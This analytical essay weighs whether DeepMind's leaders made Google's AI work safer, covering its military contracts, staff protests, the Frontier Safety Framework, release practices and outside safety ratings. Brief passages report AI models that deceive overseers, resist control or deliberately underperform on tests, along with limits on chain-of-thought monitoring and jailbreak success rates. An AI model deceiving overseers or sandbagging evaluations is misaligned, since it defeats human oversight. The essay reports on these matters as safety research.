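Hassabis and Manyika argued that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security. Two months later, Hassabis told Perrigo that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted. This is a serious argument. Since Google published its first principles in 2018, Russia had invaded Ukraine, and both sides were using drones on a scale few people had imagined when the principles came out. Someone who wants Ukraine to be able to defend itself can't easily object to every military use of AI.

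He also pointed out that capable models such as DeepSeek and Llama were now freely available. If an army can download a model nearly as good as Google's, a refusal by Google achieves less than it would have in 2014. Hassabis distinguished this technology from custom work, which Google would concentrate in areas where it had special expertise, such as cyber defence and biosecurity. He thought helping in those areas might be a moral duty.

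The 2018 principles also partly support him, because they contain the test he calls fundamental, which weighs benefits against the risk of harm. They also listed, as a factor to consider, whether Google was supplying a general-purpose tool or a custom one. But the ban on weapons was a separate item, with no exception for large enough benefits. Google kept the test but dropped the ban, so his claim that nothing had changed is misleading.

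His argument justifies some military work better than it justifies removing every specific limit. The 2018 principles already allowed cyber defence, and Google could have added an exception for helping democracies defend themselves against invasion. Turner makes a similar point in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, arguing that even if democracies will lose without autonomous weapons, a company can still supply technology for the uses it considers ethical and refuse the others.

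### The agreement for classified networks

Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The agreement amended an existing contract to make Gemini available on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The armed forces use such networks for work including mission planning and weapons targeting, as Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) notes.

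In the contract, both parties agree that Gemini "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons, unless people keep appropriate oversight and control. But the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

| | 2018 principles | 2025 principles | 2026 contract |
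|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not build AI mainly meant to injure people | No specific ban | Autonomous weapons "should not" lack appropriate human oversight |
| Surveillance | None that violates international norms | No specific ban | Domestic mass surveillance "should not" lack appropriate human oversight |
| Who judges a particular use | Google | Google | The government, within the law |

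Google denies giving the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) said the company remained committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026) reports that Google also told Reuters it was providing access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms, which Google called a responsible approach.

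These assurances depend heavily on the law and on the Pentagon's restraint. Legal experts interviewed for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said that the contract doesn't oblige the Pentagon to respect the stated limits. They also said that American agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI said that Google has to remove any safeguard in the model that blocks something lawful the government wants to do.

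Turner also doubts that Google can supervise how the military uses Gemini. Google's statement refers to access through an API, a connection that lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Google can scan an ordinary customer's requests for misuse, but Turner guesses that Gemini will run on servers inside a secure military network with no link to Google. If so, Google's staff couldn't read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning in which researchers look for signs of deception. Military staff could read it, but he doubts that they will have the training.

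Google did withdraw from one weapons project that year, a $100m Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. It left in February, after its entry had already advanced. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, though Google officially blamed a lack of resources. The decision fits Hassabis's distinction between custom and general-purpose technology, and it is the best evidence that the new principles still restrain Google. But nobody has reported whether anyone from DeepMind took part in the review, and Google had been running ethics reviews of its own since Maven. Turner objects that reviewers can reject a project only if they know its purpose, and under the April agreement Google may never learn what the Pentagon does with Gemini.

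### OpenAI and Anthropic under the same pressure

Industry pressure explains much of the 2025 change. OpenAI had dropped its ban on military uses in January 2024, and that November Meta opened its models to American defence agencies while Anthropic began offering Claude to them through the contractor Palantir. Industry pressure explains less about the terms Google accepted in 2026. Urwin (2026) reports in *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* that when Anthropic refused in February to drop its limits on military use, the government blacklisted it as a "supply chain risk", which a federal judge later blocked. OpenAI quickly made a deal, but says that it kept full discretion over its safety mechanisms. Sam Altman later apologised for the deal, calling it "sloppy and opportunistic", and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Google signed two months after OpenAI and seems to have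 accepted weaker terms, though Bullock warns that OpenAI has published only a small portion of its contract and that other clauses may undermine its assurances. Google faced much the same government as both rivals, so it could probably have asked for stronger terms.

### What the removal shows

The sums on offer were too small to explain why Google changed its mind. The Pentagon's agreements with leading AI companies were worth up to $200m each, or about 0.05% of Alphabet's annual revenue, a smaller share than Google had hoped to earn from Maven. But refusing had become riskier. In 2018 Google could calm its employees by giving up a small contract. By 2026 it was fighting antitrust cases and had just watched the government try to cut a competitor off from every military contractor. Hinton, who had left Google by then, speculated that even the 2025 change came from fear of ill-treatment by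 the Trump administration, though he said he had no inside information.

Hassabis's public statements suggest that he agreed with the new policy, though he may have disliked it and failed to stop it. If he agreed, he can't have done much to restrain Google's military work, and his name on the announcement may have made the change easier for worried colleagues to accept. If he objected in private, his objections had no visible effect on the contract's binding terms. Either way, a Google without DeepMind would very likely have reached a similar agreement with the Pentagon, and a probability of about 95% seems fair.

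DeepMind's leaders may still have had some influence on military policy. Few executives ever face a government threatening to ruin their company, and an adviser who gives way to that threat may have won smaller arguments when there was less pressure. But the sale condition was meant to hold however strong the pressure became.

### Letters, resignations and a union

The employees had less success in 2026 than in 2018. On the day Google signed the agreement, staff published a letter asking Pichai to reject all classified work, which they called the only way to be sure Google would not become associated with serious harm. More than 600 people signed it, including about 20 directors and vice presidents who signed openly, and one researcher told Nolan that the total later reached around 1,000.

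About 5% of Alphabet's workforce had signed the Maven petition, whereas the 600 signatures this time came to roughly 0.3% of a much larger workforce. One reason may be that Google never clearly told its staff about the deal, and the researcher said many had not heard of it. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, which made organising harder. Layoffs had also made employees easier to ignore.

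Turner had been trying to stop the agreement since February. He petitioned Dean to do everything in his power to block a deal without red lines, and gathered about 250 signatures from Google DeepMind and Google's research division in a day or two. Senior managers assured him throughout March that Google would not accept "all lawful use" terms. He replied with a memo predicting that it would, but as far as he could tell, the memo persuaded none of the managers.

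His campaign may have had more effect on the Pentagon than on Google. In March the *New York Times* reported that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven. The legal brief supporting Anthropic, which eighteen people from Google DeepMind had signed, added to their worries. Turner says he was responsible for eight of the signatures. Google's employees of 2018 were therefore still affecting its military business eight years later, though only by making the Pentagon wary of relying on the company.

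Turner published his account on 15 July, after leaving the company. It is the most detailed public record of the dispute, but he withholds most private conversations and acknowledges that readers can't check his descriptions of them. He knew of one senior person at Google who was working hard to stop the deal, but he doesn't name them. There may have been more resistance among senior staff than his account shows, though it didn't produce binding limits.

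More resignations followed in October. Sofia Liguori had joined the lab in 2023 to work on AI for electricity grids, according to Biddle. She stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. She had told Bloomberg that the company responded to employees' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders, which she found too vague. The BBC spoke to several other people who had resigned from Google DeepMind or were about to, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

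Others decided to stay and organise. On 12 November 2026 the Communication Workers Union and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that settles disputes over union recognition, for confirmation that they had enough support for a ballot. About 1,000 staff in product-focused roles would qualify for membership, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED. Steinhorn gives a figure of 1,200 for the London office. A union official complained that management had treated earlier talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and had listened both to employees who wanted a union and to those who didn't.

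The lab's early promises probably contributed to this unrest. The researcher who spoke to Nolan recalled a long-standing pride in "doing AI for good" and said some colleagues felt the Pentagon deal clashed with DeepMind's values. The 2018 revolt spread across Google, but by 2026 much of the most persistent opposition came from DeepMind. If the founders' ban attracted people who are now willing to resign or organise over military work, it has had an influence that the Pentagon deal didn't end.

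That influence has not yet changed a contract, and a union might not be able to change one either. When the committee orders an employer to recognise a union, British law requires the two sides to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Google could therefore decline to discuss the organisers' main demand, a right to refuse work on ethical grounds. Even if Google granted that right, it could give the work to someone else.

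## The 2023 merger and who changed whom

Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023. On 20 April, it merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. Competition had just pushed Google's managers into releasing a chatbot they had long held back, and DeepMind's leaders now came under the same pressure.

### One unit under Hassabis

The Next Web noted in its merger report that DeepMind and Google Brain had become rivals within Google. Pichai expected that combining them would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". People from DeepMind got most of the top jobs. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit, and Zoubin Ghahramani, who had led Google Brain, now reported to DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu. According to Daily Research News' *Google Merges DeepMind and Brain AI Units* (2023), Jeff Dean gave up running Google Research to become chief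 scientist, and James Manyika took over the rest of Google Research.

Hassabis gave speed as a main reason for the merger in his note to staff, which Google DeepMind published the same day. He wrote that building capable AI safely meant solving some of the hardest scientific and engineering problems of the time, which required "greater speed, stronger collaboration and execution" and simpler decision-making. He therefore presented speed as a way to achieve safety, but didn't explain why it would help. He also announced a scientific board, led by Kavukcuoglu, to oversee research direction, but no new body for safety. Pichai promised "bold and responsible development", according to Silicon Republic's *Alphabet creates new Google DeepMind unit by merging AI research teams* (2023).

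Hassabis was blunter with Mallaby, telling him around this time that it was "wartime". Mallaby is the only source for the remark, but Hassabis had little reason to invent one that made him sound less careful than he did in public.

### The end of the internal comparison

For nine years, Google Brain had given a rough idea of how Google behaved without DeepMind's founders. After the merger, a single unit built Gemini and wrote its safety policy, and outsiders could no longer tell which practices came from DeepMind and which from Google. The best remaining comparisons are large companies that never owned DeepMind, especially Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

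The merger also gave DeepMind's leaders more to lose by being cautious. They had lost almost nothing by holding back Sparrow because they had no customers. Gemini soon ran in Google's search engine, phones and office software, so a delay could affect most of the company. If a trusted insider can make a company safer, the evidence should be strongest between April 2023 and August 2026, when Hassabis ran the unit behind Google's most important AI product.

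DeepMind's habits may have spread through Google after the 2023 merger. If so, we would expect Google to have tested its models for extreme risks, published the results promptly and sometimes delayed a launch. Or Google's commercial habits may have taken over DeepMind, in which case we would expect DeepMind to have kept the tests but put the launch first whenever the two conflicted.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

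The best evidence that DeepMind changed Google is the Frontier Safety Framework, a policy that ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind published the first version on 17 May 2024 and has revised it three times since.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company first works out how a model might contribute to severe harm. It then defines a *critical capability level*, the point at which a model without extra safeguards could do so, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Researchers test new models for signs that the models are approaching this level. If a model reaches it, the company is supposed to strengthen its protections against misuse and theft, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

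Each revision of the Frontier Safety Framework widened its scope. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported that the version of 4 February 2025 included techniques for dealing with models that might trick people into giving up control. In September 2025 the company added the risk of someone using models to change people's beliefs on a large scale, and extended its oversight of models used only inside Google, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists other risks the policy covered by then: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research.

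Legg had worried since before the sale about losing control of a powerful AI, the danger that the framework treated least firmly. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* called its levels for misaligned models exploratory and gave no criteria for deciding when the risk was acceptable. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, merged this subject with the risks from automated AI research. In some areas, it also added a second set of thresholds called tracked capability levels, as Google DeepMind (2025) explains in an updated post.

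The framework has spread beyond the unit that wrote it, and Google's 2026 responsibility report cites it alongside the company's general rules on dangerous content and security. But the framework still leaves most decisions to insiders. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version, welcomes the new thresholds and stricter security but calls the governance section thin and finds limited accountability outside the company.

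Google would probably have adopted such a policy without DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI both had one by the end of 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Those three published theirs in February 2025, as they had promised to do at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and companies that opened four days after Google DeepMind published its first version. Google made the same promise and would very likely have met the same deadline without DeepMind. DeepMind can therefore claim credit for Google publishing about nine months earlier, and for whatever its researchers did better than Meta's or Amazon's.

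Google tightened its limits on AI in version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published the same day it dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Hassabis helped make both changes.

Safety research continued after the merger. In April 2025, Shah, Legg and about thirty colleagues published a 145-page plan for making AGI safe. Few companies of Google's size publish anything similar, and most of the people who wrote it worked in the tradition DeepMind had started.

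### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it experimental. About three weeks later it published a short model card, the kind of document that Mitchell and Gebru had introduced at Google. In an updated version, the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google postponed the detailed technical report until the 2.5 models were generally available. It published the report in June, almost three months after people started using the model.

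In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul, where companies had agreed to be open about how they assess risks and about any role governments play in testing. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of powerful AI, organised the letter. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments.

The dispute was largely about what counts as a release. A preview is partly a test, and a company may reasonably want to finish a model before describing it in full. But a dangerous model can do harm as soon as the public can use it, even if the company calls it a preview. Under version 3.0 of the framework, published less than a month after the letter, the company assesses risk at the first external deployment of a new model. That is a more sensible trigger than general availability, although assessing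 a risk does not by itself inform the public.

DeepMind consulted outside experts before releasing AlphaFold's predictions, but the same leaders now let the public use a much more general system before explaining its risks. This supports the view that Google's commercial habits had taken over. However, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, so the practice was hardly unique to Google.

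### Fewer papers

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The company could reportedly hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers had to satisfy more reviewers. Some said the company was also reluctant to publish results that made Gemini look worse than its competitors.

Hassabis already had doubts about open publication before the merger, so blaming only Google's managers for this would be too simple. A lab worried about helping reckless competitors would keep powerful methods secret, but it would have no safety reason to hide an unflattering comparison. That part of the report recalls the lawyers and managers who edited Google Brain's papers in 2020.

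The new limits on publishing may have improved DeepMind's effect on the world, even if they were meant to protect Gemini. A six-month delay to the Chinchilla paper, for example, might have slowed some competitors a little, and the company went on publishing its safety research under the new limits.

### Thirteen days

Google's newest models show how its caution about releases has changed. On 30 September 2026, the company said it would keep Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that everyone could use it. Google had held Argon back for 13 days, compared with almost three years for Meena. Fifteen days after that announcement, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced another model and advertised its skill at cybersecurity.

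Google published safety information much sooner than it had in 2025. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, presented Google's approach on the day of the general release. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and includes tests by outsiders. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and whether the model recognises tests and deliberately does badly on them. Google found that Argon did not significantly accelerate the AI research process as a whole, although it was automating some steps.

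Although DeepMind's habits appear to have prevailed here, Google had other reasons to be careful. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety report with each new frontier model. Competitors had also begun to restrict their most powerful models. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown software flaws, and how the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of a later Anthropic model, Fable 5, within days of its release in June. After that, any large American company would have hesitated to release a model with strong hacking skills on the first day.

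Google has sometimes been slow. By August 2026, Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its June target, according to Nolan. Nothing suggests that safety caused the delay, and employees saw it as a sign that the company was losing direction.

### How outsiders rate Google

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has experts grade the leading companies twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts judged 37 indicators, using public evidence and a questionnaire. They used the American university scale, where a C is worth 2.0 and an A+ is worth 4.3. The table compares their results with the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The letter grades are from 2026.

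| Company | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | B− | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | D | C− |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | C− | F | D+ |

Google DeepMind fell behind OpenAI in July 2025, according to the institute's announcement, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025). It has since narrowed the gap from 0.34 points to 0.27 but is still third. The industry as a whole scores worst on "existential safety", a company's preparation for AI that might escape human control. Fortune (2025) reported that every company got a D or an F for it in the December 2025 edition. DeepMind's founders worried about this danger before almost anyone else in the industry, so a D is a poor result for the unit they led.

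The scores are rough because companies decide what the experts see, and each expert can weigh the evidence differently. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a statement the institute itself organised, which called for a ban on superintelligence. Differences of a few hundredths mean nothing, but the order of the four companies was the same in both years.

Meta gives the best available idea of a large advertising company that built AI without DeepMind, and Google is ahead of it by 0.69 points. Google would probably have done better than Meta anyway, given Google Brain's work on fairness and model cards. If Google without DeepMind had scored halfway between the two, DeepMind's credit would be

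2.01 − (2.01 + 1.32) / 2 ≈ 0.35

or slightly more than the difference between a C− and a C. OpenAI and Anthropic are less useful for this purpose because people worried about AI founded both of them.

Tests of the models themselves are less flattering to Google. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, succeeds in a single attempt. In November 2026 the figure for help with chemical weapons was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If 20 attempts were independent, at least one would succeed against Neon with probability

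1 − 0.943^20 ≈ 0.69

and against GPT-6.2 Astra with probability 0.25. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can close the account of someone who keeps trying. These are also only two models, so the result says more about Neon than about Google as a whole.

The institute's comments on who has the power to halt a release are more important for judging DeepMind's influence than the scores it gave. It found that outsiders cannot tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. In 2022, outsiders also could not tell whether DeepMind's review committee had that power, and the matter was still unclear after three years under Hassabis.

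It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a voluntary system eroding before governments had built anything durable to replace it. Some companies say they would pause only if competitors did too.

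Anthropic retreated even though it has no parent company, and an independent DeepMind competing with OpenAI would probably have done the same. On speed and openness, the evidence suggests that Google's commercial needs changed DeepMind more than DeepMind changed Google, but much of this apparent influence was probably due to competition between AI companies. DeepMind's clearest contribution to Google after the merger was a more thorough way of testing models for extreme risks, though other companies adopted something similar only months later.

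### Hassabis gives up daily control

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu took over Gemini and the unit's daily operations. He reports to Pichai as a senior vice president and does not have the title of chief executive. Hassabis told staff that AGI was close and that he would spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Nolan reported that Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the news.

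Dean announced his departure the same day. He and three former Google colleagues, including Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, are starting Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research. Alphabet is investing in it and will supply computing power. Noam Shazeer, whom Google had paid so much to bring back, had already left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had left for Anthropic.

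The changes weaken the argument that Hassabis protects the public by taking part in Google's decisions. He presumably still talks to Pichai, and as Alphabet's chief scientist he can raise objections that few employees could. But he no longer runs the unit that decides when a Gemini model is ready, and neither of his new titles is known to give him the right to stop a release. A legal right for DeepMind to block a launch would have survived the reshuffle.

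Hassabis's influence on Gemini may have faded earlier. *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (Sen, 2026) quotes a former employee who said that Hassabis was rarely seen in the Gemini area of the London office and was "known but not seen". The source is one anonymous person with an unfavourable opinion of him. If the account is accurate, Hassabis met with other executives but had less contact with the people who built the models, who would have known first about any problem.

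Kavukcuoglu, a DeepMind veteran, may carry on some of the lab's habits. But he has said much less than Hassabis about the dangers of AI, so outsiders have less to hold him to.

DeepMind's founders do have a new public platform, the DeepMind Institute, which the company opened in September to study the effects of AGI on society. Legg, Hassabis and Manyika lead it. 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, says Legg used the occasion to warn that AI's abilities must not get ahead of safety. He also thought a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow the release of frontier models was worth considering. Google released Argon to everyone four weeks later.

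In one of the institute's first articles, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan criticised OpenAI, writing that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become worryingly harder for people to follow and that competition might discourage companies from fixing such problems. Their concern is reasonable, but Google gave up nothing by publishing criticism of its main competitor. A similar article about Gemini would be much better evidence of the institute's independence.

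### What later conduct could reveal

Hassabis's move creates a rough experiment, because Google's conduct before August 2026 can be compared with its conduct afterwards. Suppose that someone gives equal probability to three explanations of Google's safety work under Hassabis: his personal influence, habits that had spread from DeepMind to the rest of the unit, and outside pressure from laws and competitors. Suppose also that the chance of a clear decline in the year after he stepped back is 60% if his influence was the main cause and 20% on either of the other explanations. If the decline happens, the probability that he had been the main cause rises from a third to

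0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.6

If it doesn't happen, the probability falls to

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8 + 0.8) = 0.2

and the other two explanations get 40% each. Continued good conduct would therefore count against Hassabis's personal importance, but it would not show whether DeepMind's habits or outside pressure deserved the credit.

The first few months since Hassabis stepped back have brought no obvious decline. Google's report on Argon came out faster than the one on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released when he was in charge. However, researchers must have planned much of the work on Argon before then, and SB 53 had changed the rules between the two releases.

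Conduct that no law requires would be more informative. Google could publish full reports on experimental models as soon as the public can use them, or name a body that can stop a launch over Kavukcuoglu's objections. It could hold back a finished model because of its own test results while a competitor was selling a similar one. If Google did these things and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did not, DeepMind's habits would be the most likely explanation.

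As Alphabet's chief scientist, Hassabis could also provide some evidence himself by trying to revive Turner's proposed review body for military contracts, which Dean never took up.
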